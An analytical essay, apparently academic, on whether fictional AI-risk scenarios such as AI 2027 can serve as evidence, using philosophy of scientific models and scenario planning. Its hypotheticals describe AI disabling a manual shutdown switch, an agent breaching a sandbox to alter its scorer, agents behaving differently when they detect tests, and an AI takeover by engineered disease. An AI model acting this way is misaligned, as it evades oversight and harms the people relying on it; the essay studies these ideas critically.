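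An author who invents only plausible events still selects the ones that make a good story. A film about a robot revolt needs a revolt, so its makers will include one whether or not real robots are likely to rebel. Reassuring stories in which robots obey their owners likewise give no reason to expect real robots to be obedient.

Yudkowsky also considers the defence that science fiction is an author's attempt to imagine the future, so readers might as well use the thinking the author has already done. This defence works only to the extent that the author's knowledge affected the plot, as it might when an engineer writes a story because something at work alarmed her. Even then, a reader who doesn't know which parts of the story come from that knowledge can't tell which parts to trust.

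### Marcus on *AI 2027*

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI progress, applies this scepticism to *AI 2027*, the most widely discussed AI scenario. In his 2025 essay *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he calls it a work of fiction and argues that it persuades largely through narrative technique rather than forecasting.

His most important complaint is that the story gives no real account of how anyone gets from one AI system to the next. There are five, Agent-1 to Agent-5, each much more capable than the last. Agent-2, for example, improves every day because data centres produce synthetic (computer-generated) training data. Marcus accepts that this has worked well for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. But nobody knows how to produce and check such data about, say, the effects of a 30% tariff on the world economy. Where a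 reader might want to know how Agent-3 works, the story turns to the US president, who has seen an early version in a briefing. Marcus regards this as a way of hiding the missing explanation.

He also objects that *AI 2027* gives no serious analysis of alternatives. He acknowledges its two endings in a note, but they branch only after the fictional company has built Agent-4, so neither helps a reader who doubts that anyone will have built Agent-4 by then.

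Marcus then tries to show how improbable the darker ending is. He supposes that it requires eight independent steps, each with a 5% chance, which gives a combined probability of about 4 in 100 billion. This is the weakest part of his essay, because he stipulated the numbers. If each step had an 80% chance instead, the combined probability would be about 17%. The steps are also unlikely to be independent, since an AI that writes excellent software would make several of the later steps easier. Norton's test applies to critics as well, and Marcus gives no evidence that 5% is a generous figure.

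Some of Marcus's evidence is also out of date. He mentions that OpenAI had still not released GPT-5 after more than two years, but OpenAI released it in August 2025. His complaint about missing causes doesn't depend on that example, though faster progress than he expected does weaken his case that the steps are all unlikely.

He judges the supporting material more favourably. He calls the appendix on when AI might write software better than any human "thoughtful", and says it makes a decent argument that this could happen by 2027. He adds that only one of its three forecasts gives this a chance of at least 50%. Norton would approve of this reading of *AI 2027*, in which the appendix can support a claim about software and the story adds no further support.

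### A review of 81 papers

While Marcus criticised one scenario, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, looked for hidden assumptions across the academic literature on existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. They searched two large databases of academic publications, Scopus and Web of Science, on 27 September 2024 and found 233 records. After removing 45 duplicates, they checked the remaining 188 for relevance, kept 110 for closer reading and analysed 81. At least two of the three researchers read each of these 81 papers.

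They found that a considerable proportion of the papers linked the loss of control over AI to properties such as consciousness, sentience or autonomy. Authors tended to assume that AI would acquire these properties instead of giving evidence that it could. Richmond's method suggests that many of these authors have made their task harder, because a system might resist correction without being conscious.

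Bareis and colleagues also found many numerical estimates. One author put the chance of human-level AI within the next few years at 5% and assumed that it would be an existential risk as soon as it existed. The reviewers think such figures make speculation look objective. Almost none of the papers discussed the money, computer chips, infrastructure and political conditions that AI development depends on. An exception was a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argued that rapid growth in machine intelligence would run into limits such as the difficulty of making ever smaller transistors.

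The reviewers would allow speculation, but they argue that a possible future is more convincing when its premises are stronger. They suggest testing those premises by asking, for example, whether an author assumes that AI abilities will grow exponentially. They also suggest asking whether an author has a financial or political interest in drawing attention to AI. On Norton's view, an author's identity can't make a thought experiment succeed or fail, because readers can check the argument for themselves. But asking about an author's interests is reasonable when readers rely on the author's word, as they do when a company keeps the details of its scenarios secret.

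The review covers only part of the field. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that their two databases miss some publications and apparently some points of view. They also cite an earlier finding that blogs, books and other work without peer review dominate this debate, so their sample leaves out much of the writing that has shaped it. They searched before *AI 2027* and the EU's Code of Practice were published. They also report how common each assumption was in words such as "many" and "almost no" rather than counts, so readers can't tell how many weak premises a typical paper has.

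Their conclusion also goes beyond their findings. They say that the futures in these papers are better described as "wishful worries" than as plausible developments that policymakers must prioritise. Weak arguments in 81 papers would show that those papers give little support to their claims, but not that the claims are false or that nobody has a better argument.

### What people can learn from working out a scenario

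Someone who already accepts a scenario's premises can still learn from it, because people don't see every consequence of their beliefs at once. The sceptic's case seems to imply otherwise, but that would be true only of a perfect reasoner, and Norton doesn't claim that people reason perfectly. He gives the example of early set theory, which assumed that any property defines a set. Bertrand Russell considered the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If this set is a member of itself, it isn't, and if it isn't, it is. Russell therefore showed that the assumption was false without making any new observation.

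Ajmani and colleagues give an example from technology design. Designers using one well-known method are supposed to consider every "stakeholder", meaning anyone who uses a system or is affected by it. They might accept this harmless-sounding definition for years and realise only when they work through a case that it also includes people such as the owners of for-profit prisons.

The grid story could teach an engineer something in the same way. Suppose she knows that the AI approves the maintenance schedule, and that the manual switch won't work in an emergency unless someone replaces its backup battery every year, but she has never connected these facts. In the story, the AI keeps postponing the replacement until the switch no longer works. When the engineer reads this, she may reasonably become more worried about her own grid, although she has learned no new fact about its equipment. Norton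 would be right to say that the two facts and a short inference provide all the support, but she had not made that inference until she read the story.

### When surviving a search is evidence

A defender of scenarios can also answer the argument from likelihood. Even if the existence of a convincing story has a likelihood ratio close to 1, its survival under criticism can have a ratio further from 1. Let H now be the claim that every step in the grid story's route to harm would work in a real grid. Experts check the story for anything that would block this route, such as an independent safety device that the AI could not influence.

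Suppose the story has an 80% chance of surviving the search if the route is open. The figure is below 100% because experts sometimes reject a step that would work. If the route is closed, suppose the story has a 40% chance of surviving because the experts miss the block. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.4, which is 2. A reader who began with a 10% probability that the route is open, or odds of 1 to 9, should move to odds of 2 to 9, about 18%.

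If the experts find a block, the ratio is 0.2 divided by 0.6, or one third, and the reader should move from 10% down to just under 4%. Raising the estimate when they find no block would not be justified if finding one could not lower it. Even then, finding no block supports only the claim that the route is open, not the claim that any AI will take it.

These numbers are invented, and the result depends mostly on how often a search misses a real block. If experts missed only 10% of real blocks, a route's survival would raise the probability that it is open from 10% to about 47%. If they missed 80%, its survival would have no effect. A serious search is therefore one that a closed route is much less likely to survive than an open one.

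This requires people who can recognise a block. For the grid story, they would include AI researchers, engineers who design protective equipment, and operators who have dealt with real blackouts. They also need a reason to look hard, so it would help to reward them for finding a block and to choose people who don't work for the author. The author has to describe each step precisely enough that someone could refute it. A sentence such as "the AI gains control of the backup systems" is hard to refute because it doesn't specify which systems or how.

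The author must also not quietly repair the story after every objection. If the experts point out a safety device and the author adds a line in which the AI disables it, that line is another premise and needs its own evidence. With unlimited repairs, any story will survive whether its route is open or closed, so the ratio returns to 1.

Readers also need to know how many scenarios failed. Suppose a team examines five routes that are all in fact closed, and each has an independent 40% chance of surviving the examination. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. If the team publishes only a survivor, the result will look impressive, even though the team would probably have found a survivor with every route closed.

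Organisers could measure how well their experts find blocks by including some scenarios with a block the organisers already know about. If the experts missed the known block in eight out of ten of these scenarios, their failure to find one in the grid story should reassure its author very little.

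## The view that a scenario can inform if its inferences are justified

Even a flawless argument about an invented system supports a conclusion only about that system. Applying the conclusion to real systems requires a further explanation of why it carries over. Engineers face the same problem when they test scale models, and they have a good solution to it.

In *Scientific Representation*, Nguyen and Frigg (2022) describe a shipbuilder who needs to know how much resistance an ocean liner will meet at sea, and who measures the resistance on a 1:100 model towed through a tank. Multiplying the result by 100 gives the wrong answer. William Froude, a nineteenth-century British engineer, found that friction and wave-making each cause part of the resistance and need separate calculations. To study the waves, the shipbuilder has to tow the model at a tenth of the ship's speed, because at that speed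 it makes the same wave pattern as the ship. The ship's wave resistance is then the model's wave resistance multiplied by the ratio of the amounts of water they displace, which is about a million because volume grows with the cube of length.

The shipbuilder could not have learned any of this just by deciding that the model stands for the ship. Several philosophers have tried to work out what else is needed for surrogative reasoning, which means learning about one thing by studying another.

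### Suárez and Contessa

The philosopher Mauricio Suárez holds that a model represents a target only if it directs competent users to the target and allows them to draw specific inferences about it. An inference is specific if nobody could draw it from an arbitrarily chosen sign for the target, so a salt shaker chosen to stand for Madagascar doesn't qualify. The inferences don't have to be true, so an inaccurate model can still represent its target.

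Suárez deliberately stops there, because he doesn't think representation has a deeper nature for philosophers to discover. Gabriele Contessa objected that this doesn't explain how users arrive at their inferences. In Contessa's account, the user interprets the model by pairing each relevant object in it with exactly one object in the target, and does the same for properties and relations. Nguyen and Frigg reply that some good models don't allow such a pairing. For example, physicists study phase transitions, such as a metal becoming magnetic, with a model that contains infinitely many sites, although a metal bar has only finitely many molecules. An AI scenario in which one company stands for a whole industry wouldn't fit Contessa's account either.

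### The DEKI account

Nguyen and Frigg call their own account DEKI, after its four parts: denotation, exemplification, keying up and imputation. One of their examples is a machine that the economists Phillips and Newlyn built from pipes, tanks and valves to model an economy. It is a model, and not just plumbing, because its users give its parts an economic meaning. Moving water stands for money changing hands, a valve's position for the tax rate, and the water level in a certain tank for a bank's reserves. The users also need a scale, such as one litre of water for every million units of the model's currency.

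For Nguyen and Frigg, a model is an object together with an interpretation of this kind. The interpretation makes the machine an economy-representation, in the sense in which Goodman called a picture a unicorn-picture. It doesn't yet connect the machine to any country's economy. To represent the British economy, for example, the machine must meet four conditions.

First, it has to denote the British economy, which a user can achieve by deciding that it does.

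Second, it has to *exemplify* some economic features. An object exemplifies a feature if it has the feature and also refers to it. A royal blue swatch in a paint shop exemplifies its colour but not its rectangular shape, which it would refer to only in a different context, such as a geometry lesson. The machine contains no money, so it has economic features only under its interpretation. If two litres of water a minute reach the treasury's tank, the machine exemplifies a treasury income of two million a minute.

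Third, the machine needs a *key*, a rule that translates the features it exemplifies into claims about the target. Froude's rule for wave resistance is a key. The map of the London Underground also has one, which passengers use to identify the red line as the Central line, rather than to infer the color of its tunnels. A cautious key for the machine might carry over only the direction of a change. If opening the tax valve reduces spending in the machine, users would infer that higher taxes reduce spending in Britain, but not by how much.

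Fourth, users have to *impute* at least one of the translated features to the British economy, which means claiming that the economy has it. If the claim is false, the machine misrepresents the economy but still represents it.

Nguyen and Frigg leave the key for the users of each model to fill in with knowledge from their field. If an AI scenario comes without a key, readers will probably assume the simplest one, which is that real AI will do whatever the fictional AI does. That is like multiplying the model ship's resistance by 100, or not multiplying it at all.

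DEKI also explains how people can learn from a *targetless model*, such as a model of a bridge that nobody builds. The model denotes nothing, because there is no bridge. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it is still a bridge-representation and can exemplify features such as stability. An engineer can use it to conclude that a bridge of this design would stand if built.

A scenario about future AI can support the same kind of conditional claim before any such AI exists. For example, it might support the claim that if utilities install a certain kind of system, that system will resist correction, without showing that utilities will install one. The bridge engineer has an advantage over the scenario's author, because the key from models to bridges comes from long experience with real bridges.

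### What people can discover in an invented system

The AI in a scenario exists only in a description, so nobody can measure it the way a shipbuilder measures a model ship. It may therefore seem that nobody can discover anything about it that its author didn't decide. Many scientific models have the same difficulty, because they describe things that don't exist, such as infinite populations and perfectly rational buyers. In *Models, Fiction and the Imagination*, Levy reviews the *fiction view*, which compares these models to the people and places in novels.

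Much of this work relies on Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe. Suppose some children in a wood agree that every tree stump is a bear. If there is a stump behind a bush, then in their game there is a bear behind the bush, even if none of the children has noticed it. The stumps are props, and the agreement is a rule that determines what the players should imagine. Walton treats the text of a novel as a prop too, and distinguishes what is explicit in it from what is only implied under the rules for reading it.

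Nguyen and Frigg's second main example, in which a stunt planner wants a car to jump across a half-open Tower Bridge, shows why this distinction matters. The planner imagines a perfect sphere moving up one of two sloping planes in a vacuum, with only the Earth's gravity acting on it. The description doesn't mention how fast the sphere must go to reach the other side. Newton's laws give the minimum speed as

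v = √(g · l · (1 − cos α) / sin 2α),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the bridge and α is the angle of its raised halves. If the bridge is 60 metres long and the angle is 45 degrees, the minimum speed is about 47 kilometres an hour. At 30 degrees it is about 34. The planner was free to stipulate the sphere and the planes, but then had to calculate the speed.

Readers of the grid story have no such calculation to do. They can discover something in a scenario only if it follows from what the author stipulated, so they need to know which rules of inference to use. According to Levy, the rules for scientific models come from logic, mathematics and the relevant discipline, and don't depend on what the modeller intends. People who read about an AI may instead rely on their familiarity with stories about disobedient machines. If two such readers disagree, they have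 no comparable way to settle it, whereas two planners who use Newton's laws will calculate the same speed.

The fiction view has more trouble with the step from an invented system to a real one. Adam Toon treats a model as a prop that prescribes what people should imagine about a real object. In his example, readers of *The War of the Worlds* should imagine that aliens have made a hole in the dome of St Paul's Cathedral. They shouldn't conclude that the hole exists, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Toon doesn't explain which imagined things people should infer about the target. Models without a target are also difficult for this version of the view. Toon holds that they are about fictional characters, while Levy has argued that something without a target is not a model. Levy's position is too strict for engineers, who often model things that nobody ever builds. DEKI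 handles these cases better, and its key provides the step from model to target that Toon leaves out.

### Five tests for an inference

DEKI explains how users get from a model to a claim about its target, but users can also derive claims from a bad key. In *Scientific Representation: An Inferentialist-Expressivist Manifesto*, Khalifa, Millson and Risjord (2022) therefore start by asking when scientists are justified in moving from a result in a model to a conclusion about the world. On their definition, a model represents a target if and only if it has scientifically justified consequences that answer questions about the target.

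An inference has to pass five tests to be justified: relevance, characterisation, measurement, derivation and no defeaters. Their main example is a pair of equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed independently:

dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = δxy − γy

These equations need an interpretation to be about anything in particular. Ecologists use x for the number of prey animals and y for the number of predators. The prey multiply at rate α, and predators eat them at a rate that depends on the numbers of both. The predators multiply when they have prey to eat, and die or leave at rate γ.

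*Relevance* requires that researchers can use the model to answer their questions. Those questions also determine which simplifications they can accept, since a false assumption is harmless if it doesn't distort the answers.

*Characterisation* requires good reasons for interpreting the parts of the model in a particular way. The term αx, for example, implies that prey would multiply without limit without predators. No real species does this, so ecologists debated whether αx could plausibly represent population growth.

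*Measurement* requires sound values for the quantities in the model that affect the answer. Ecologists used the Hudson's Bay Company's fur-trade records, which showed a ten-year cycle, to apply the equations to lynx and rabbits in nineteenth-century Canada. They found the values difficult to estimate, and some of the results fitted so badly that ecologists joked that the rabbits must be eating the lynx.

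*Derivation* requires that the result follow from the model. When both rates of change are zero, the equations give a stable balance at x = γ/δ and y = α/β, so the model implies that the two populations can remain constant.

The final test, *no defeaters*, requires that no fact refutes the conclusion or undermines the inference from the model to it. A disease killing the rabbits might be such a fact. Checking the mathematics would not reveal the disease, because it would not appear in the equations.

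Khalifa and colleagues describe justification as something a scientific community establishes, for instance through peer review and wider debate. A scenario does not pass these tests just because its author says it does. Community scrutiny is a much more demanding standard than stipulation, although a community can also be wrong.

### Objections to DEKI and the five tests

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jared Millson and Mark Risjord have argued that DEKI can't distinguish justified inferences from unjustified ones. If a shipbuilder multiplies the model ship's resistance by 100, the key is wrong, but all four of DEKI's conditions still hold: the model denotes the ship, exemplifies resistance and comes with a key, and the shipbuilder imputes the result to the ship.

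Nguyen and Frigg can reply that their aim is to explain representation, and that whether claims based on a model are true is a separate question. This is a fair defence of DEKI as a theory of representation, but it means that meeting the DEKI conditions doesn't make a scenario evidence, because its author can stipulate the key as easily as the plot.

Khalifa and colleagues face the opposite problem. They want to explain representation in terms of justified inference, but their tests may already assume representation. To pass the characterisation test, for example, ecologists have to interpret x as the number of rabbits, which looks very much like deciding that x represents the rabbits. Khalifa and colleagues call this the *smuggling objection*.

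They answer that characterisation connects x to the words "rabbit population", not directly to any rabbits in Canada. The words do refer to rabbits, but how words refer is a question about language, and they hold that scientific models represent in a different way. This reply won't persuade Callender and Cohen, who think models and words represent in fundamentally the same way. The philosopher Lorenzo Sartori also argues that the account struggles to avoid the objection.

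The smuggling objection matters less for AI scenarios than for the theory of representation. If the tests assume that x stands for rabbits, they can't fully explain what representation is, but they can still identify a badly supported inference about rabbits. A reader of an AI scenario can therefore accept DEKI's description of how the inference works and use the five tests to judge whether it is well supported.

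### Two scenarios compared

Two short scenarios show how much difference this makes. In scenario A, someone builds a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and it destroys humanity.

In scenario B, developers train an AI agent to maximise its score on a test. The agent may use only certain files and machines. The scorer, which is the program that calculates the score, is outside this permitted area, and the barrier around the area has a flaw. Suppose the agent would score 60 out of 100 by doing the work honestly, and 100 if it got through the barrier and altered the scorer. If it tried and failed, it would have less time for the work and would score 50. With a probability p of getting through, its expected score from trying is

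100p + 50(1 − p) = 50 + 50p.

This is more than 60 whenever p is above 0.2. An agent that cares only about its score therefore has a motive to cross the barrier if its chance of success is better than one in five.

In DEKI's terms, A currently denotes nothing, because no superintelligence of this kind exists. It is a superintelligence-representation, much as a picture can be a unicorn-representation. It exemplifies destructiveness only because its author stipulated that. It has no stated key, so readers are left to assume that a real superintelligence would do the same. If someone built one, A could meet all four conditions with that crude key and still give no reason to believe its conclusion.

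B can denote an existing type of system, since developers do train AI agents on scores. It exemplifies a motive that depends on the scores and on the quality of the barrier. Its author could also state a modest key, for example that the more strongly a real agent pursues its score, the more likely it is to have some motive to reach the scorer under these conditions. This key would not carry the figure of one in five over to real agents, because that figure depends on invented scores.

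The five tests show more clearly what each scenario lacks.

People usually turn to a scenario like A to learn whether a superintelligence would destroy humanity. A contains an answer but no way to work one out. B can help answer the narrower question of when an agent trained on a score would have a reason to leave its permitted area. Its author still has to explain why that is relevant to larger risks, because altering a test score is a long way from a catastrophe.

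**Characterisation.** A does not specify what the superintelligence wants, what it can do or how it came to exist. B is described in terms that engineers understand, such as scorers and access permissions, but it assumes that an agent trained to maximise a score will try to maximise it. Training favours behaviour that scored well during training, and an agent might learn that behaviour without caring about the score. This assumption needs as much scrutiny as the ecologists gave to αx.

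B includes several measurable quantities, such as the agent's honest score and its chance of getting through the barrier, while A includes none. One can show that a motive can arise in B without knowing the exact values of these quantities, but would need them to estimate how often real agents have such a motive.

The destruction of humanity doesn't follow from anything else in A. In B, the agent's motive to cross the barrier follows from the scores and the barrier, and it disappears if the barrier is perfect or if honest work already earns 100. If a failed attempt reduced the score to zero, the agent would have a motive to cross only if its chance of success were above 60%, instead of 20%. But B establishes only a motive. To conclude that the agent will try to cross, we would have to add that it notices the flaw and acts on it, and we would need another argument to conclude that it will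 succeed.

**No defeaters.** Defeaters to A are hard to look for because A has no mechanism for a fact to interfere with. B's mechanism is specific enough for critics to suggest some. For example, developers might have trained the agent never to leave its permitted area, or a monitoring system might stop every attempt and make the score zero. B's author must show that these safeguards are absent or would fail.

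A's failure does not show that superintelligence is safe, since there may be a good argument elsewhere that it is dangerous. B is much stronger, but so far it supports only the claim that, under certain conditions, an agent that pursues its score would have a motive to cross.

### Measuring systems that don't exist yet

Khalifa and colleagues don't require every inference to pass the measurement test with values from its own target. If they did, no scenario about future AI could pass, because nobody can measure a system that hasn't been built. They accept, without any measurements, the inference that predator and prey populations can be stable under some conditions, provided it passes the other tests. Similarly, B can support a claim about when a motive arises before anyone has measured a future agent.

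A claim about how often future agents will cross barriers needs values, and the only ones available come from present systems. Researchers could put current agents in an environment like the one in B, vary the scores and the strength of the barrier, and record how often they try to cross it. Real incidents that resemble B would also be relevant. Anthropic's blackmail experiment shows that researchers can observe real models in invented situations, but it tested how models respond to being replaced, so it doesn't supply the values B needs.

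Present agents would then correspond to the model ship, and future agents to the liner. This is reasonable, because shipbuilders also use models to design ships that don't exist yet. But the shipbuilder's measurements would be of little use without Froude's key, which he based on theory and many observations. AI researchers would need a comparable rule for how the tendency to cross changes as agents become more capable. They could look for one by measuring several generations of agents, predicting how the next generation will behave, and checking the prediction when that generation arrives.

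The bridge jump shows how such a rule can go wrong, because the planner's sphere meets no air resistance and a real car does. Nguyen and Frigg explain that the planner can still use the result if the car's path approaches the sphere's path as air resistance approaches zero, and if the real air resistance is small. They call a rule of this kind a *limit key*. It fails if behaviour changes abruptly at the limit. Their simplest example is a function that equals 1 for every number except zero, where it equals 2. Measurements at other numbers, however close to zero, don't reveal its value at zero.

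Both conditions are doubtful for AI. Future agents may differ greatly from present ones, so measurements of today's agents should support claims about the next generation better than claims about a distant superintelligence. Behaviour might also change suddenly. For example, an agent might stay inside its permitted area in every test until it could recognise tests, and then behave differently outside them. Sudden change could also make agents safer than B suggests. An agent might pursue its score in every ordinary task but still follow a firm rule against crossing barriers, so it would differ from the agent in B only when a higher score required crossing one.

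Evidence about present systems can therefore help a scenario pass the measurement test only to the extent that there is also evidence for the key. A researcher who has measured only one generation of agents cannot tell whether the tendency is rising, falling or about to jump.

### Criteria for judging a scenario

These accounts suggest five criteria that readers can apply to any scenario. The first three require little more than careful reading, but the last two require knowledge of the field.

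1. **The author does not stipulate the conclusion.** This comes from Walton's distinction between what a work states and what it implies, which Levy applies to models. A reader can test it by deleting the conclusion and trying to work it out from the rest. If someone deletes the sentence in which the grid story's AI disables the manual switch, nothing else in the story implies that it would.

2. **Changing the mechanism changes the result.** This combines Suárez's requirement that inferences be specific with the derivation test of Khalifa and colleagues. Suppose the operators in the grid story understood the AI's goal perfectly from the start. If the author would still have written the same blackout, the misunderstood goal does not explain it.

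3. **The author states the key.** This comes from Nguyen and Frigg. Readers need to know which features of the scenario are supposed to carry over to the world and in what form. For a story such as *AI 2027*, a key would specify whether they should take its dates literally or only the order of its events.

4. **There is evidence for the stipulated features.** This comes from the characterisation and measurement tests. The author of the grid story would need evidence that utilities would let an AI control their switches, and that training could give it a goal its operators misunderstand.

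5. **The author answers the known defeaters.** This comes from the last of the five tests. If engineers point out that grids have protective devices that work without any software, the author has to show that those devices would fail to prevent the blackout.

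## The view that scenarios show possibilities and expose assumptions

A scenario that fails some of these criteria can still be useful, because people don't always need to know that an outcome is likely. Such a scenario may rebut an argument that something could never happen. Working a scenario out step by step can reveal an assumption that its author never stated. A planner who compares several scenarios can find out whether a measure works in all of them or only in the one its supporters expect.

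### What a coherent story shows about possibility

"The switch could work" has two meanings. Suppose an engineer hasn't opened the cabinet that holds the grid's manual switch. In one sense, the switch could work because nothing she knows rules it out. Philosophers call this *epistemic possibility*. In the other sense, the switch can't work if the backup battery is dead, whatever she knows.

A coherent story can establish at most that its events are consistent with what the reader knows. A reader who has never heard of the conservation of energy may see nothing wrong with Norton's motor, which powers itself through a generator, but a physicist knows that nobody can build it. Showing that the blackout in the grid story could happen would require evidence about the world, such as a test on real equipment or a similar failure elsewhere.

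Some arguments need only the weaker kind of possibility. Some philosophers doubt that the idea of superintelligence makes sense, since intelligence may be a collection of separate abilities that don't add up to a single quantity. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) mention an answer from Bostrom, who imagines a being that has the same thoughts as a human, but a trillion times faster. This scenario makes sense of at least one form of superintelligence. It doesn't show that anyone could build such a being, because that depends on facts about computers and energy that the scenario leaves out.

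A story can also show that an argument for something being impossible is bad. Suppose a manager says that the AI can't disable the manual switch because the two aren't connected. In one version of the grid story, the AI keeps postponing the replacement of the switch's battery, so the lack of a connection isn't enough to rule this out. The manager may still be right, since the technicians might replace the battery every year regardless of the AI's maintenance schedule, but he now has to argue from that fact.

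### Four stories in which humanity survives

Most writing about existential risk from AI describes how people might die. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who are philosophers, describe how they might survive. They start with an argument that has two premises:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

"Extremely powerful" here means capable of threatening humanity's survival. "Destruction" includes extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, and a world in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. If humanity survives, at least one premise must be false, and Cappelen and colleagues describe two ways each premise could fail.

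In a *technical plateau*, scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming powerful enough to be dangerous. Cappelen and colleagues reply that AI systems may help researchers improve AI, and that millions of systems with only human-level abilities could be dangerous if they ran much of the economy and many weapons. Their time frame is a few thousand years, so an obstacle such as a shortage of training data would have to last far longer than a few decades.

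In a *cultural plateau*, humanity bans the research. Governments would have to agree that the danger is real, give up large benefits and trust their rivals to do the same. An accident might persuade them, but small accidents are unlikely to be enough, and large ones are less likely. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but no such disaster has yet held back a technology for a thousand years.

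In *Alignment*, the second premise is false because powerful AI systems exist but their goals give them no reason to destroy humanity. They needn't be kind, and an AI that cared only about obscure mathematics would qualify. But such an AI would still need chips and energy that people also want, and it might resist their attempts to control it. If it left the Earth, companies would build another one that was more useful to them.

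The last story is *oversight*, in which people reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying them. This would be hard because safety tools depend on fallible parts and would have to work almost perfectly for a very long time. Researchers would also respond to each period of safety by building more powerful systems.

These stories are useful because someone who expects humanity to be fine has to decide which of them to believe, and each calls for a different response. A technical plateau requires almost no action. Someone counting on a ban should prepare to propose one after the next serious accident, while someone counting on oversight should invest in monitoring.

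Cappelen and colleagues also hope to shift the burden of proof to sceptics, whose survival stories may be as speculative as any story about destruction. This is a fair challenge to a sceptic who is confident that a particular safeguard will work. But a sceptic can reasonably doubt the second premise without knowing how it will fail, just as a person can doubt a long proof before finding the mistake in it. So the two premises still need support, even if the survival stories are weak.

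### Buterin on the defences in *AI 2027*

Cappelen and colleagues call their stories the four main paths to survival, which allows for others. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, described what looks like a fifth when he criticised the darker ending of *AI 2027*. In that ending, an AI named Consensus-1 secretly infects almost everyone with engineered diseases in mid-2030 and then triggers them with a chemical spray.

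In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) accepts the story's fast timeline for the sake of argument, although he expects slower progress. He objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly as they are. He finds this hard to reconcile with an infographic in *AI 2027* that shows medicine curing cancer and even ageing by 2029. He argues that if one AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-best AI should be able to install air filters and disease sensors in buildings.

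Buterin gives figures for what such defences might achieve. Cleaner air might reduce the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger immune systems by a factor of 1.5. Together they would reduce it by a factor of 18. If each patient would otherwise infect 15 people, each would now infect fewer than one on average, and the outbreak would die out. These figures are guesses, and an AI could design a disease to get around the defences. But his argument doesn't require the defences to work perfectly, because a good chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI already in a strong position.

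Buterin's alternative also has assumptions, which he states. Consensus-1 must not control all the local authorities responsible for physical security, be able to hack everyone's defences at once, or have persuaded people that they don't need defences.

In the comments on his post *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo agreed that a rival company with a trustworthy AI could prepare such defences quickly enough. However, he expected power to be too concentrated by then, and thought that a rival six months behind would probably lose. Tom Davidson answered that a takeover would depend on physical infrastructure that takes years to build, so a six-month lag shouldn't matter much. Abram Demski disagreed with Buterin, arguing that the best AIs would all be on the same side and could supply defences that didn't work.

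Kokotajlo also conceded that a real takeover would probably be messier, and said he and his co-authors had been under pressure to keep the story short and simple. He challenged Buterin to write his own version in three to five pages, and predicted that Buterin would struggle to explain who builds the protective tools before the leading AI can undermine them.

This exchange made the disagreement much more precise. A reader of *AI 2027* could easily accept the ending without noticing that it depends on everyone else's defences staying weak. Kokotajlo's answer replaces this assumption with an explicit one: that nobody will have a trustworthy AI close enough behind the leader to matter. Neither his story nor Buterin's gives much evidence about whether this is true, but people now know what evidence to look for.

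Buterin's alternative also exposes a gap in the four survival stories. Cappelen and colleagues define an extremely powerful AI as one that can threaten humanity's survival, so better defences raise the level of ability an AI needs to count as extremely powerful. The first premise could then fail even without a scientific barrier or a ban.

### Scenario planning

Buterin and Kokotajlo disagree about which future to expect. Scenario planners try to make decisions without settling that question. They examine how a strategy would perform in several plausible futures. Convergence Analysis, a research group that has applied this method to existential risk from AI, recommends using it alongside forecasting because both AI experts and experienced forecasters have a poor record of predicting AI.

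A planner begins by choosing some important uncertainties and a few possible values for each. One uncertainty might be when AGI arrives, with the values "in about 5 years", "in about 20 years" and "business as usual". Another might be how hard it is to make AI safe, with the values "easy", "intermediate" and "very hard". Combining these values gives nine scenarios.

The number of combinations grows quickly as uncertainties are added. Convergence Analysis describes a study of EU competition law by Hua and Belfield that has five uncertainties. Four have three possible values and one has six, which makes 486 combinations, so Hua and Belfield examined most of the uncertainties separately. This makes the work manageable but can hide how the uncertainties interact. For example, a planner considering timing alone might prefer AGI to arrive later, but prefer it sooner if AGI turned out to be easy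 to make safe.

For example, suppose a utility is considering two measures to prevent the blackout in the grid story. It could give the AI a long trial before connecting it to the grid, which helps only if operators can detect a wrong goal during the trial. Or it could install a manual switch, which helps only if the AI can't tamper with it.

| | Operators can detect a wrong goal | Operators can't detect it |
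|---|---|---|
| AI can't tamper with the switch | Both measures work | Only the switch works |
| AI can tamper with the switch | Only the trial works | Neither works |

Adopting both measures protects the utility in three of the four futures. Nobody has shown that the four futures are equally likely, so this doesn't mean the plan has a 75% chance of working. The utility could also refuse to let an AI control the grid, which would prevent this blackout in every future but give up whatever benefits the AI offers. To decide whether that is worthwhile, it would have to estimate how likely the bottom-right future is. Convergence Analysis likewise accepts that most strategies will work only in some scenarios, so planners still have to judge which scenarios are more likely.

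The UK's Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) to help policymakers prepare for different ways AI might develop. The five narratives combine six uncertainties and leave out any new action by the UK government, so that officials can add a policy of their own and consider what it would change.

### Testing a policy by writing out what happens

In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, proposes a related test for individual policies. It asks anyone who proposes a policy to write a plausible scenario in which the policy makes the world better. While writing, the proposer has to keep asking what happens next and whether each government or company is acting on its incentives.

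Writing out a scenario can expose a plan that is little more than a slogan. Many American strategies include beating China to AGI, for example, but the writer Gwern asks what the United States would do during the year before China caught up. It might sabotage Chinese projects, sell China the technology or just enjoy the economic growth, and "win the race" doesn't specify which. Similarly, a plan to retrain workers who lose their jobs to AI may depend on an analogy with earlier technologies. Anyone who writes out the story has to explain why AI wouldn't soon be able to do the new jobs too.

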